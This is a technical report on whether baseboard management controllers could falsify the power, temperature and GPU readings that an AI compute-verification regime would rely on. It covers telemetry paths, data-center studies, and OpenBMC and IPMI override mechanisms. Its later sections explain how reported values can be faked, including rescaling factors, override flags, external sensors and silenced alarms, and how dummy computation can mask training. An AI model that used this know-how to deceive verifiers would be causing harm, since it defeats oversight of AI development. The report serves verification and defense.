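# Baseboard management controllers as a shared control point for data-center telemetry

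## What a baseboard management controller does and how its readings travel

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that monitors and controls the rest of the machine. It reads the server's power, temperature, voltage and fan sensors, keeps a log of hardware faults, and lets administrators restart or repair the server from another building. Data centers use BMCs because a server that has crashed cannot report its own condition. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is off. The host consists of the main processors, memory and operating system, which do the server's ordinary work.

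### A second computer on the board

In *Lights Out*, an August 2026 slide deck, the security researcher HD Moore calls the BMC "an always-on server attached to your server". The BMC has its own processor, memory, user accounts, and flash chip for firmware and settings. It usually runs its own copy of Linux, though the HPE firmware that Moore analyzed runs a real-time operating system called INTEGRITY. No host software runs on the BMC. Reinstalling the host's operating system rewrites the host's disk but does not change the BMC.

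The BMC also runs whether or not the host is on. An auxiliary supply line powers it as soon as the server is connected to mains power, and it boots and starts listening on the network before any host firmware has run. It keeps running after the host shuts down and stops only when the mains power is cut. This independence makes the BMC useful for monitoring, but it also means that security software on the host cannot see what the BMC is doing. NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that BMC firmware is "highly privileged" and that an intruder could use it to control a server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools.

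Some server makers sell BMCs under their own names, such as HPE's iLO, Dell's iDRAC and Lenovo's XCC. Other makers license MegaRAC, a firmware package from AMI, or build on OpenBMC, an open-source project. OpenBMC is the clearest example of how a controller handles a reading, because anyone can read its code and documentation.

### IPMI and Redfish

Outside software communicates with a BMC through one of two standard protocols. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell first released in 1998. Version 1.5 added network access in 2001, and version 2.0 added encryption in 2004. IPMI uses short requests and responses, in the same format whether a request comes over the network, from the host or from another controller in the chassis (Intel, 2015).

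IPMI places the BMC between software and the measuring hardware. A program requests a reading by sensor number, and the BMC returns a value. The BMC also stores a separate record describing what kind of sensor it is. The designers wanted one controller chip to suit many boards. In their example, the same analog input can appear as a +5-volt sensor on one system and a −12-volt sensor on another when only the records are changed. Fault events go into a log in the BMC's permanent storage, and IPMI has commands to read that log, clear it and add entries to it. IPMI also defines a command for setting a sensor's reading.

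Redfish does the same job as a web service. Version 1.0, released in August 2015, used ordinary web requests to read and change data, and "actions" for operations such as a system reset (InfoQ, *Redfish*, 2015). DMTF, the industry association behind the standard, names large and hyperscale data centers as its main concern and has extended Redfish from servers to most data-center equipment. The standard is still growing, and DMTF released a new set of definitions in April 2026 (*Redfish Schema Bundle Readme*, 2026).

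A Redfish sensor entry is easier to read than an IPMI one. It gives a number, a unit and a type, such as power in watts, temperature in degrees Celsius or rotation in revolutions per minute. It can also label the reading's source with one of three categories defined by DMTF: a physical sensor, a report from software or a device, or a "synthesized" value, which comes from a calculation that the BMC does not disclose. A power figure can therefore conform fully to the standard even if no sensor measured power directly. The label can help a careful reader identify such figures, but the reader depends on the BMC to supply it correctly.

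Redfish also supports metric reports, which suit fleet monitoring better than requesting readings one at a time. DMTF's *Redfish Telemetry White Paper* (2022) describes these reports as sets of readings that the BMC assembles at fixed intervals, whenever a value changes, or on request. The BMC can store a report, send it to a subscriber, or both, and it can calculate averages, minimums and maximums. One example in the paper collects power statistics from three server trays every tenth of a second. Another records power once an hour and keeps the latest 256 entries.

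Manufacturers do not have to provide any of this. According to HPE's *The Redfish telemetry service*, some types of server may lack the service. In the DMTF presentation *Redfish Telemetry Streaming and Reporting Proposal*, Jeff Autor (2024) complained that existing products tend to support only vendor-designed reports, so an operator with servers from several makers cannot use one report definition for all of them.

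### From a power supply to a dashboard

Take an invented server that is drawing 1,490 watts. Its power reading passes through six stages before anyone sees it.

1. A power supply, or a chip on the supply line, measures voltage and current. One such chip is the subject of Texas Instruments' *TPS25990* (2022), a datasheet. It multiplies input voltage by input current and holds the product as a count between 0 and 1,023. How many watts the top count stands for depends on the board's electrical design. If each count is worth 2 watts on the invented server, the chip holds 745. BMC software has not touched the number yet.

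2. The BMC fetches the count over a wire on the board. Power devices commonly use PMBus, a command language that runs over a slow serial bus called SMBus. Electronic Design's *PMBus Takes Command of Data Center Power Issues* lists separate commands for input power, input current, output power and output current. The BMC's software chooses which device to ask, and for which quantity.

3. A driver in the BMC's operating system turns the count into a physical unit. For devices that send raw counts the rule is value = (count × 10⁻ᴿ − b) ÷ m, where m, b and R are constants for that model of device. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel driver pmbus* shows a driver's author typing these constants into a table. With m = 1, b = 0 and R = 3, a count of 12,000 becomes 12 volts. The invented server's 745 becomes 1,490 watts, and a wrong constant here would put every later figure out by the same proportion.

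4. A sensor program picks up the driver's value and publishes it to the rest of the firmware. In one of the two sensor packages that OpenBMC documents, this happens once a second unless someone sets another interval. The program can multiply the value by a gain and add an offset, both of which it takes from a configuration file on the BMC. The result becomes an object on an internal message bus, where other programs in the BMC find it.

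5. A protocol program translates the object for the outside world. Redfish can pass on 1,490 as it stands. IPMI has to fit the reading into a single byte, a whole number x from 0 to 255, which the receiving software turns back into a reading as (M × x + B × 10ᵖ) × 10ʳ, using factors that it fetches from the BMC. OpenBMC works through the case of a voltage: 4.986 volts goes out as x = 249 with M = 20, B = 0 and r = −3, and arrives as 4.98. A power sensor with M = 8 and no other factors covers 0 to 2,040 watts in steps of 8, so the invented server's reading goes out as 186 and arrives as 1,488 watts.

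6. A collector gathers readings from many BMCs, stores them by time and feeds a dashboard. Prometheus and Telegraf are two widely used collectors. They can poll each BMC in turn, which Autor calls inefficient for continuous monitoring, or receive reports that the BMCs send. By October 2025, Autor (2025), in *Redfish Telemetry Streaming and Reporting*, was presenting a revised format in which each record carries a time, a name, a label and a value, ready for a time-series database. DMTF still described it as work in progress.

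Software therefore handles the number at every stage after the measurement, and stages 2 to 5 take place inside the BMC. Redfish can encrypt the connection between the BMC and the collector, which stops a third party from altering the reading in transit. But the encryption begins only after stage 5, so it does not prevent the BMC from sending a false reading. The BMC also timestamps the records, so the recorded times can also be false.

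In OpenBMC, comparing a sensor's Redfish and IPMI readings does little to verify them, because both interfaces draw on the same internal object. Matching readings show only that both translations worked. *OpenBMC platform telemetry*, a design document by Piotr Matuszczak (2019), proposed building the project's Redfish telemetry on the same sensor architecture.

A temperature reading differs from the power reading mainly in its first stages. In an example from OpenBMC's documentation, a chip with two temperature inputs reports in thousandths of a degree, so 30,125 means 30.125 °C. A line in the configuration file names the inputs "ambient" and "cpu", and other lines set the warning limits, which are 10 and 40 °C for the ambient sensor. The value then passes through the sensor program and out by either protocol, as the power reading does.

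Fan hardware measures rotation, and the driver reports it as a speed. DMTF recommends that manufacturers present fan speed in Redfish as a percentage, which requires another conversion in firmware. More importantly, the BMC often controls the fan as well as reading its speed. In OpenBMC, the object that holds the measured speed may also hold a target speed. A fast fan is therefore evidence of heat only if the firmware sets the target according to the true temperature. Someone who controls the BMC could, in principle, make the fan actually turn at a speed consistent with a false temperature.

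### Reading from inside the host, and sharing its network port

Everything so far describes the out-of-band path, on which readings leave through the BMC without relying on the host. The in-band path runs through the host's operating system and need not involve the BMC. For AI servers, its most important tool is NVML, NVIDIA's software library for reading a GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds and utilization. A monitoring program on the host calls the library, the GPU's driver supplies the values, and the program sends them over the host's ordinary network connection.

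Some in-band readings still come through the BMC. IPMI defines an interface between the host's processors and the BMC, and a program on the host can use it to request the same sensor readings that a remote collector would get. Someone who compared that program's figures with the BMC's network reports might believe they had two sources when they had one. The interface is also another route into the controller. According to Moore, it does not authenticate the host, and in the OpenBMC code he examined, commands sent through it run with administrator rights by default. Control of the host's operating system can therefore lead to control of the BMC without a BMC password.

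How separate the BMC is from the host also depends on its physical network connection. With a dedicated management port, the BMC has its own cable and switch port, and network staff can put all the BMCs on a separate network with strict access rules. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network card, which sorts incoming messages by hardware address and network tag, so both computers use the same cable and switch port. Moore points out that the BMC is then behind access rules that were written for the server.

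The same chip supports both arrangements. The board's designer chooses between them, often years before anyone plans the data center's network, but an IPMI command can also switch a BMC from one to the other. This requires an administrator's account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, while a less privileged account is enough on Huawei machines. In both arrangements, Moore also found an internal network link between the host and the BMC that does not pass through any switch. A network diagram that shows a separate management network is therefore weak evidence that the host cannot reach the BMCs. CISA lists network segmentation among the protections that organizations often overlook.

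### What else the login controls

An account on a BMC gives access to much more than sensors. Moore lists the host's keyboard, screen and mouse, its serial console, its power switch, its firmware updates and its boot media. Access to the boot media lets an administrator present a disk image to the server as if it were a USB drive and start the machine from it. These are ordinary product features, and staff who look after thousands of servers in locked halls depend on them.

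IPMI gives each account a privilege level, such as user, operator or administrator. An administrator can create accounts and install firmware. An operator can control the host's power in 24 of the 25 product lines that Moore tabulates, choose its boot device in 25 of 26, and clear the event log. Reading sensors requires only the user level, the lowest that an ordinary account normally gets. The firmware declares these levels for each command, but Moore cautions that the levels a device actually enforces have to be measured separately. Privilege levels also restrict access only if the login is secure, and IPMI's login has had serious flaws since at least 2013.

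In principle, a collector could work with an account that can read sensors and do little else. But fleet software usually does more than gather readings. It may also install firmware, change settings and restart machines, which requires administrator accounts on every server. The NSA notes that such tools let administrators manage large numbers of servers remotely. Autor's proposals similarly aim to let an operator send one telemetry configuration to a whole fleet without knowing the details of each machine.

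A fleet's management plane consists of all its BMCs and the network, accounts and software that control them and collect their readings. It is meant to let a few people act on many machines at once, so an intruder who obtains those people's accounts can do the same.

### Why a verifier might want these readings

An agreement might limit how AI developers may use their chips. The operator, the party that runs a data center, might then declare that some of its chips stood idle last month, or that they served a finished model to customers and trained nothing new. The verifier, the party that checks such claims, could compare the declaration with records of power and activity, since chips under heavy load draw more power and give off more heat than idle ones. BMC readings are appealing for this purpose because most servers already produce them, they continue when the host's own software reports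 nothing, and power readings reveal little about the operator's code or data. A power reading can show that chips were busy, but working out what they were doing takes further inference, which researchers have begun to test on GPU readings.

A verifier could ask for power, temperature, fan speed and GPU utilization together, so that a cheat would have to falsify all four and keep them consistent, but this fails if all four share a weak point. The failure of several safeguards at once from one shared cause is called a common-mode failure. A BMC is a plausible cause of one because it handles many of a server's readings and has wide powers over the host that produces the rest. The management plane extends the problem from one server to the fleet. In verification, the threat may also come from the operator, who may have a reason to lie and already holds the administrator accounts.

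Could one compromised management plane falsify every host-reported metric that an AI verification regime relies on? A host-reported metric is any reading that reaches the verifier through the monitored server, whether by its operating system or its BMC. Readings from facility meters, which measure power on a rack, a feeder or the building's supply, are not host-reported. Researchers and criminals have taken over BMCs many times, but there are far fewer known cases of anyone falsifying the readings. Access to a controller makes falsification possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it or could do it across a fleet without being noticed.

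## Fleet-wide readings on Summit and on current AI clusters

To recognize a false reading, a verifier needs to know how much untampered readings differ. The best-documented fleet is Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Engineers there collected BMC readings from every server throughout 2020 and compared the servers' combined power with the building's meter readings.

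Summit no longer runs. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) ran it for a year beyond its planned five years because researchers still wanted the computing time, according to OLCF's *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024). OLCF's notice to users, *2024 Notable System Changes* (2024), scheduled Summit's decommissioning for November 15, 2024. A newer sensor study covers its successor, Frontier, and Meta has described how it measures power in a large AI cluster.

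### How Summit collected its readings

Summit had 4,626 servers, or nodes, each with two main processors, six NVIDIA V100 GPUs and a BMC running OpenBMC. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) reports that each BMC supplied over 100 metrics once a second, covering the power and temperature of individual components. The whole machine produced about 460,000 readings a second.

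Controllers built into the main processors passed measurements to the BMC, which sent them out over a separate management network whenever a value changed. Sixteen service computers each received streams from 288 BMCs and ran an IBM collector, which gathers sensor readings and alerts from OpenBMC and distributes them to subscribers. The service computers forwarded the readings in batches to a central message bus that fed databases and displays. A change at a sensor took 4.1 seconds on average to reach the point of analysis. The scientific programs did not slow down, because the whole path was out-of-band.

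The sixteen service computers made the system manageable but concentrated the risk, because someone who controlled them could have altered the fleet's record without touching a single BMC. This part of the path also had an accidental common-mode failure. Shin and colleagues mention in a footnote that software problems in the aggregation stage lost a significant amount of temperature data in spring and early summer 2020.

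Oak Ridge used the readings mainly to run its cooling plant. Water entered each cabinet at about 71 °F and left at 85 to 94 °F. Warmer supply water would have saved energy if the chips could tolerate it. According to OLCF, staff combined the BMC readings with job records, local weather and data from the plant's own controller to judge how warm the water could be. Programmers also used the GPU power readings to see how well an application was using the GPUs.

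The cooling plant also provided physical evidence that did not pass through the BMCs. When large jobs started, Summit's power could jump by 7 megawatts within tens of seconds, and the cooling load began to rise about a minute later. If an operator reported idle servers while the water came back hot, the two records would conflict. But water temperature responds slowly and gives only a coarse measure of load, and the same laboratory ran both Summit's servers and its cooling plant.

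### Adding up the nodes and checking the meters

Shin and colleagues estimated the power of the whole cluster, and of individual jobs, by adding up the input power of the nodes. This was difficult because each node's once-a-second reading covered only 500 microseconds, or 0.05% of the time, and the BMCs had no counter that accumulated energy between readings. The BMCs also didn't timestamp the readings, so the collectors did so when the data arrived, which was 2.5 seconds late on average and up to 5 seconds late at worst. With two power supplies on each of 4,626 nodes, there were also more than 9,000 sensors that could each be slightly wrong.

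To reduce these errors, the researchers averaged each node's readings over 10 seconds before adding them. They then checked the sums against meters on the main switchboards, which distribute power to the cabinets. For each switchboard and each 10-second window they computed

difference = M − (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

where M is the switchboard meter's average power and P₁ to Pₙ are the average powers of the n nodes that it feeds. If a meter shows 1,171 kilowatts and the nodes add up to 1,300, for example, the difference is −129 kilowatts, or 11% of the meter reading.

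The real figures were close to this example. The sums differed from the meter readings by 11% on average, and the mean difference across the switchboards was −128.83 kilowatts, meaning that the nodes reported more power than the meters measured going to them. That gap equals the maximum draw of 56 nodes, so a later section considers how much false reporting such a gap could hide.

Cables and transformers between the switchboard and the nodes lose some power as heat, so the meter should show slightly more than the nodes do. It showed less, so the real error in the sensors or the meters may have been larger than 11%.

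Random sensor errors cannot explain much of the steady 11% gap. When n sensors err independently, the relative error of their sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a thousand sensors, each typically off by 5%, would give a total that is off by only about 0.16%. A gap of 11% needs a cause that pushes most of the readings in the same direction, such as a shared calibration error. Shin and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they noticed that the average gap varied between switchboards and suspected an external factor.

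The researchers found that the 11% gap between the meter readings and the node sums was stable. The two rose and fell together by the same amounts, and the differences stayed close to their averages. Since the researchers were interested mainly in changes in power, they accepted the gap as a caveat and used the node readings without correcting them.

A verifier could take a similar approach, with more care, by measuring the normal gap between the two figures for each switchboard and then looking for departures from it. But this works only if nobody falsified the readings while the verifier was measuring the normal gap. Nobody at Oak Ridge had a reason to falsify them, so the comparison tested how accurate the sensors were, but not how well the method would detect deliberate deception.

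### Sensors at three levels on Frontier and Portage

Two sensors can disagree because they measure at different points in the circuit. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (April 2026), McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues tested this on two systems that use AMD chips. One, Frontier, has 9,856 nodes with four GPUs each. The other, Portage, is a 128-node cluster at HPE whose chips combine CPU, GPU and memory in one package.

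Frontier and Portage both measure power inside the chip package, on the motherboard just before the final voltage conversion, and for the whole node. The researchers wrote a program that switches GPUs between idling and full load at fixed intervals, then ran it on up to 512 GPUs on Frontier and 480 combined chips on Portage. Because they knew when the load changed, they could see how closely each sensor tracked the changes.

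On Frontier, power derived from the on-chip sensors was about 9% lower than power from the motherboard sensors in every benchmark. The researchers had expected a gap of 5% to 10%, because the voltage conversion between the two sensors loses some power as heat. Both readings can be correct, so a verifier would be wrong to treat the mismatch as fraud.

On Portage, the motherboard readings for two of the four chips in each node were about 30 watts too high because network cards shared the chips' power lines. Once the researchers knew the wiring, they subtracted 30 watts from those readings. On Frontier, the network cards add about 60 watts to the node total but don't affect the individual GPU readings. A verifier comparing sensors therefore needs to know how each server model is wired, and the operator or manufacturer will usually have to supply that information.

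Timing caused larger errors. The GPU firmware on Frontier smooths the average power figure before reporting it, over a period that AMD does not document. With one second of load followed by one second of idling, the smoothed figure never reached either true level. The researchers avoided the smoothing by reading the GPU's energy counter instead and dividing the increase in energy by the elapsed time:

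power = (E₂ − E₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

If the counter rises by 2.24 joules in 4 milliseconds, the GPU drew an average of 560 watts over that time.

Sensors lag behind sudden changes, so McDaniel and colleagues trust readings only from the middle of a period of steady activity. For a period that runs from tₛ to tₑ, the reliable part runs from tₛ + d + r to tₑ − d − f, where d is the sensor's delay, r its rise time and f its fall time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and rise and fall times of 0.5 seconds each, a 10-second job gives reliable readings from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds, while a one-second job gives none. Comparing two sensors outside this window would produce many false alarms.

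The motherboard sensors are useful to a verifier because they measure a GPU's power without relying on the GPU. In this study, however, all the readings reached the researchers' software in-band, through the Linux system on the host, so someone who controlled the host could have changed both the on-chip and motherboard readings. The motherboard readings would be independent evidence only if they reached the verifier by a different path from the on-chip ones.

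The study also shows that even a perfect energy record may not reveal that two runs solved the same problem. It compared a standard benchmark with a version that solves the same problem using mostly lower-precision arithmetic. The GPUs drew similar power in both, but the lower-precision version finished much sooner, so average energy per node fell from 179.9 to 38.5 kilojoules.

### A 150-megawatt AI cluster

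Meta uses power readings to decide how much work it can get out of a fixed electricity supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, May 2026) describes a 150-megawatt site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Power enters through main switchboards rated at around 3 megawatts each. It passes through smaller switchboards to power panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, which feed the racks.

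The most convenient readings come from the power supplies in each rack. Each power supply averages its measurements over one second, and monitoring software logs a value every few seconds. These readings cover the whole fleet but are consistently too high. Meta's engineers found this by connecting an oscilloscope to a rack's input and comparing the racks' total with the meter on their power panel. They think the likely causes are differences in averaging and a deliberately cautious design, since a reading that was too low could lead an operator to overload the circuit.

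A similar bias might explain why Summit's nodes reported more power than its switchboards did. The two systems have different power supplies, though, and nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

Oscilloscopes are too intrusive to install across the site, and a panel meter cannot separate one rack from another. Meta therefore kept the power supply readings and corrected them statistically. Its engineers found that the 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest to the panel meter. With a reading every three seconds, this is roughly the fourteenth lowest of the minute's 20 values. The corrected figure is useful for running the site, but it is not fully independent of the panel meter, because the engineers chose the correction to match that meter.

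Meta uses these readings to set GPU power limits. Before the hardware arrived, it planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts, well below the maximum of 1,200, so that more GPUs would fit within the site's power supply. Measurements on the installed racks showed room to raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by about 2% to 3%. During operation, a program called Dimmer monitors the electrical equipment and lowers GPU power limits when a panel or switchboard approaches 97% of its capacity. It averages power over seven seconds to avoid reacting to brief spikes.

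Dimmer gets its measurements from the facility's equipment through a separate polling system, which uses industrial protocols such as Modbus and BACnet and reads critical devices as often as every three seconds. Smaller sites can also have separate measurement systems. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) used a software developer's tool to measure GPU power, while facility software collected power and current readings from the rack's power strip over the network. An intruder who controlled only the BMCs would not control such meters. An operator controls both, so a verifier who distrusts the operator would need its own meters or a way to secure the existing ones.

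An operator that relies on the readings has a strong reason to keep them accurate for its own use. If Dimmer received falsely low values, it could let a circuit overload and trip a breaker, which would stop the site's training jobs. But the operator could still give Dimmer the true readings and send altered ones to a verifier.

A dishonest operator could also disguise a training job by changing the power draw itself, without falsifying any reading. Large training jobs alternate between computation and communication, so thousands of GPUs raise and lower their power together. These swings can endanger electrical equipment and destabilize the grid. To protect its equipment, Meta's engineers wrote a program that fills the dips with dummy calculations, drawing up to about 800 watts per GPU. On a large training cluster, it completely removed the training-related pulses and affected performance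 by less than 3%. The same kind of program could hide training from detectors that look for these pulses in GPU readings, because even an accurate meter would record smooth power.

### How a GPU's readings reach the BMC

On an AI server, the BMC can report readings for individual GPUs as well as the server's total power. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* documents how the company's power-management software reads power and temperature on its DGX servers, from the H100 generation to the GB300. The software logs in to the BMC and takes the readings through Redfish. On the B200 and GB200 models, these include each GPU's current power, accumulated energy and temperature. The BMC also reports the power of the whole chassis.

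The same interface can set each GPU's power limit, which in NVIDIA's example for a B200 can range from 200 to 1,000 watts. As with fans, the BMC can therefore control what it measures. An intruder with the right account could slow a GPU down by lowering its limit, and the resulting low power reading would be accurate.

The BMC gets its GPU readings from the GPU itself. In *nvidia-gpu*, a code change for OpenBMC, NVIDIA engineer Harshit Aghera added a sensor program that fetches the power value from the GPU and makes it available through Redfish. In his test on a GB200 server, Redfish showed 27.229 watts for one GPU. A related OpenBMC change does the same for temperature.

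The temperature request travels as a message in MCTP, a standard format for communication between a BMC and the devices on its board. Google has published software for NVIDIA's management protocol that includes commands to read a device's temperature in degrees Celsius and its power in milliwatts. The general pattern is an industry standard, and the Open Compute Project's *GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* specifies MCTP for carrying messages to GPUs and other accelerators. It also specifies a separate protocol, SPDM, for attestation, in which a device signs a statement of which firmware it is running. That statement would help a verifier trust the GPU's firmware, but it would not by itself prove that the BMC passed on a later power reading unchanged.

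NVIDIA GPUs also have an out-of-band channel called SMBPBI. AMI's commercial BMC firmware supports both SMBPBI and MCTP, according to the company's *NVIDIA GPGPU AP Data Sheet*.

The GPU's power value is therefore already a digital number when the BMC receives it, whereas the server power reading traced in the previous section was a raw count that the BMC's driver had to convert. The BMC does not measure the GPU's power, but it can still replace the value it receives.

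### Whether the BMC and NVML give independent readings

A verifier might compare the GPU power that the BMC reports with the in-band figure from NVML. If both readings came from the same firmware inside the GPU, a match would show that neither path had altered the number, but not that the number was accurate.

The public evidence suggests a common source but does not quite prove it. NVIDIA's documentation is clearest on how the GPU handles power limits. According to *Managing Power Capping*, a limit can come from the GPU's built-in firmware settings, from the host through nvidia-smi (a command-line tool built on NVML), or from outside the host through SMBPBI. The PMU, a unit inside the GPU, compares these limits and applies the most restrictive one.

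In the NVIDIA forum thread *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a user named Enrico reported that he could not raise a GPU's power limit above 700 watts with nvidia-smi. He eventually found another limit in the server's BMC. After raising that to 900 watts, he could set the GPU's limit to 900 watts with nvidia-smi.

So both channels set limits through the same unit inside the GPU. It would be natural for that unit, or other firmware on the same chip, to supply the power readings for both, and Aghera's code confirms that the BMC takes its value from the GPU. But NVIDIA's public explanation concerns limits and does not expressly cover readings. NVIDIA's list of technical documents, *Collateral References*, identifies an out-of-band specification and a telemetry catalog by their numbers on NVOnline, a document service separate from the public guide. Those two documents are the most likely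 places to find a definite answer. Until NVIDIA publishes one, a verifier should assume that the BMC and NVML readings share a source.

Yang et al. (2023) ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an NVIDIA A100, and nvidia-smi reported between 80 and 200 watts because the GPU's power sensing covered only part of the running time. If the BMC had reported the same underlying samples, it would have repeated the error, and the agreement would have seemed to confirm the reading. Malicious GPU firmware could likewise send the same false value to both nvidia-smi and the BMC.

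A mismatch between power readings would not prove tampering, because two untampered readings from one sensor can differ if one is smoothed and the other is not. McDaniel and colleagues saw this on AMD's chips. NVIDIA documents the BMC's GPU power figure as an average on H100 servers and as instantaneous on B200 servers.

The comparison is still useful because it can expose an intruder who has altered only the host's software or only the BMC. To check the GPU's own figure, a verifier needs a sensor outside the GPU. The chassis power reading may come from such a sensor, but it travels through the same BMC. On Meta's cluster, the nearest meter on a separate path that Ardestani and colleagues describe is at the power panel. At the planned 49.2 kilowatts per rack, one panel can feed at most four GPU racks, so its meter gives a single total for up to 144 GPUs.

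## Writable sensor values in OpenBMC and IPMI

A BMC can report a false reading without running any malicious code. The reading is a variable in the BMC's software, and both the IPMI standard and open-source BMC firmware have functions that set it directly. Engineers use these functions to add measurements from other parts of the server, to test fans and alarms, and to check boards in the factory. Their existence is not evidence that anyone has used them to deceive.

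### The IPMI command for setting a reading

IPMI requires a controller with sensors to support a command for reading them. The command for setting a reading, which replaces the measured value with one the sender chooses, is optional. Even an ordinary reading may not be current because, according to Intel, the controller can either take a measurement when a request arrives or return a value it stored earlier.

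Writable sensor values let the BMC report things it cannot measure itself. In the specification's example, the data comes from the BIOS, the firmware that starts the host and later handles some hardware events. The BMC reports this data alongside readings from its own sensors. A verifier who collected this data over the management network would receive it out-of-band, even though it came from the host.

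A sensor's record can include a flag that marks the sensor as settable, and the BMC returns an error if software tries to set a sensor that does not allow it. IPMI requires few other checks. The BMC need not compare the new reading with the sensor's alarm state, so a temperature sensor could report 95 °C with no alarm, though a manufacturer may choose to reject such combinations. The command that sets the reading can also supply details for the sensor's next event message, which typically goes into the fault log.

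Software can also change how a reading converts into watts or degrees. The conversion factors are in the sensor's record, and IPMI has commands to delete records and add new ones. The invented server described earlier sent its power over IPMI as the number 186, which a factor of 8 converted to 1,488 watts. If the factor in the record were 4, the receiving software would calculate 744 watts from the same number.

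IPMI's designers deliberately provided no command to set or clear one measurement, an optional counter of the hours a server has been powered on. Companies use the counter to track warranties, and Intel explains that changing it would defeat that purpose. An AI verifier would similarly use power and temperature readings as evidence, but IPMI does not protect those readings in this way.

Privilege levels limit who can send the set command remotely, but host software, its main intended user, may not need an account at all.

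### Manufacturers' limits and test functions

The standard lets manufacturers decide whether to include the set command and which sensors it can change. Dell's manual for the PowerEdge C6145 server lists the command as supported for fan devices only, while its manual for the PowerEdge C8000 lists the command without that restriction. A verifier therefore needs to check each server model, even among servers from the same manufacturer.

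The command is also useful for testing software. *ipmi* (Le Goater, 2019), a code change for the emulator QEMU, added it to a simulated BMC. Developers can then see how a monitoring program responds to an unusual reading without overheating a real server. The simulation is incomplete because setting a reading beyond a sensor's alarm limit does not generate an alarm event.

openUBMC, another open-source BMC firmware project, has a separate function for sensor tests. openUBMC's *Set Sensor Reading* (2025) describes a manufacturer-specific IPMI command that starts a test on one sensor, gives it a chosen reading, and can later stop the test. The project first documented the command in June 2025 and still listed it in August 2026. The documentation leaves the required privilege level blank, so an operator would have to test which accounts can use the command. It also gives no time limit for a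 test. An engineer who forgot to stop one could leave a false reading in place by accident.

### How OpenBMC handles a value from outside

OpenBMC has a separate program for each type of sensor, such as fan, voltage or power supply sensors. These programs publish their values on the BMC's internal message bus. Their documentation, *dbus-sensors*, lists Redfish, IPMI and fan control as users of those values.

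The sensor program distinguishes between its own updates and values that other programs try to write. In the shared code that OpenBMC uses for its sensors, the program accepts an outside value if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sensor is of a type that accepts outside values.
- The BMC is in manufacturing mode.
- The firmware's maker included an option that allows unrestricted override.

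Otherwise it returns an error. When it accepts a value, it publishes the new number, checks the alarm limits against it, and sets an internal flag. From then on it ignores new readings from the hardware.

The shared code never clears that flag. The flag is off when the program first creates a sensor, so restarting the program should restore the hardware reading. Until then, a single write keeps a false value in place. The program does not publish the flag, so a collector receives an ordinary number.

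A host shutdown can still reveal an overridden sensor. Some sensors work only while the host is on, and their readings normally go blank when it is off. After an override, the shared code would keep publishing the false number. A verifier could look for this at planned shutdowns, although an intruder who expected the check could restart the sensor program first.

The alarm limits have weaker protection than the readings. The same code lets another program on the bus change a limit without meeting any of the three conditions, and saves the new limit in the BMC's configuration. Someone could therefore silence a temperature alarm while leaving the reading accurate.

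The check on outside values dates from 2021. Two years earlier, a developer asked OpenBMC's mailing list how to fake temperatures to confirm that the fans sped up and slowed down correctly (rgrs, 2019, *Faking Sensor Readings*). The developer had tried to change an air-inlet temperature from 18.5 to 50 °C, but the reading stayed at 18.5. James Feist, an Intel engineer, replied that the machine appeared to be using OpenBMC's other sensor package. He said the value was writable in the package described here, including through Redfish.

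Another developer in the thread said his team had altered the kernel driver to produce false readings on request. The later check on outside values would not stop this method, because the sensor program gets its hardware readings from the driver. These developers were testing their own machines, but their work shows that faking a reading inside a BMC is an ordinary engineering task for someone who can change its software.

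In *Fan PWM settings via Redfish*, Lee (2021) wanted remote clients to be able to set fan speeds and proposed replacing the Redfish server's own build option for overriding sensors, which Intel's developers had added. Lee's *Modify set-value function from external* then moved the check from the Redfish server into the sensor programs, which had previously accepted any outside value that reached them over the bus. The new check applies regardless of protocol, but the unrestricted option remained after the move.

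### Five ways to change a reported value

The least conspicuous way to change a reading is to change its scaling factor. Sensor programs need these factors because the circuit often reduces or converts a quantity before measuring it. For example, a board might reduce a 12-volt supply to 1.2 volts, so the program divides the measurement by 0.1 to recover the original voltage. If someone changed that factor to 0.125, the program would report 9.6 volts.

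A false scaling factor would suit a dishonest operator better than a fixed false value, because the reading would still follow the real load. If the invented server's power program multiplied its readings by 0.4, a real draw of 1,490 watts would appear as 596. Comparing the servers' total with a facility meter's could expose the change, unless the false factor was already in place when the verifier measured the normal gap between the two totals.

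OpenBMC also has an external sensor type that accepts values from outside sources. Lehan (2021), in *ExternalSensor in dbus-sensors*, explains that the other sensor programs are mostly tied to local hardware and to one physical quantity, whereas an external sensor can represent any quantity OpenBMC supports. In Lehan's example, the host sends values through the IPMI set command, but the sensor works the same way if they come through Redfish or a later protocol.

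The main safeguard in this design is a timeout. One sample configuration gives a device temperature a timeout of 4 seconds. If no update arrives within that time, the program replaces the reading with "not a number", a special value that software cannot mistake for a temperature. This protects against a source that has stopped working, but a source that sends a false value every second would not trigger the timeout. The timeout is also optional, and without one the last value never expires. The configuration includes a minimum and maximum, which help set the scale IPMI uses, but the program does not reject values outside that range.

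A third function marks individual sensors as writable. The IPMI server checks this setting before it writes a value. OpenBMC's *Sensor mutability interface* describes it as a production feature that makes a few sensors writable without opening all of them. It is particularly useful for fans, because OpenBMC represents the signal that drives a fan as a sensor value, and changing that value is a normal way to control the fan. Redfish had no equivalent setting when OpenBMC introduced this one.

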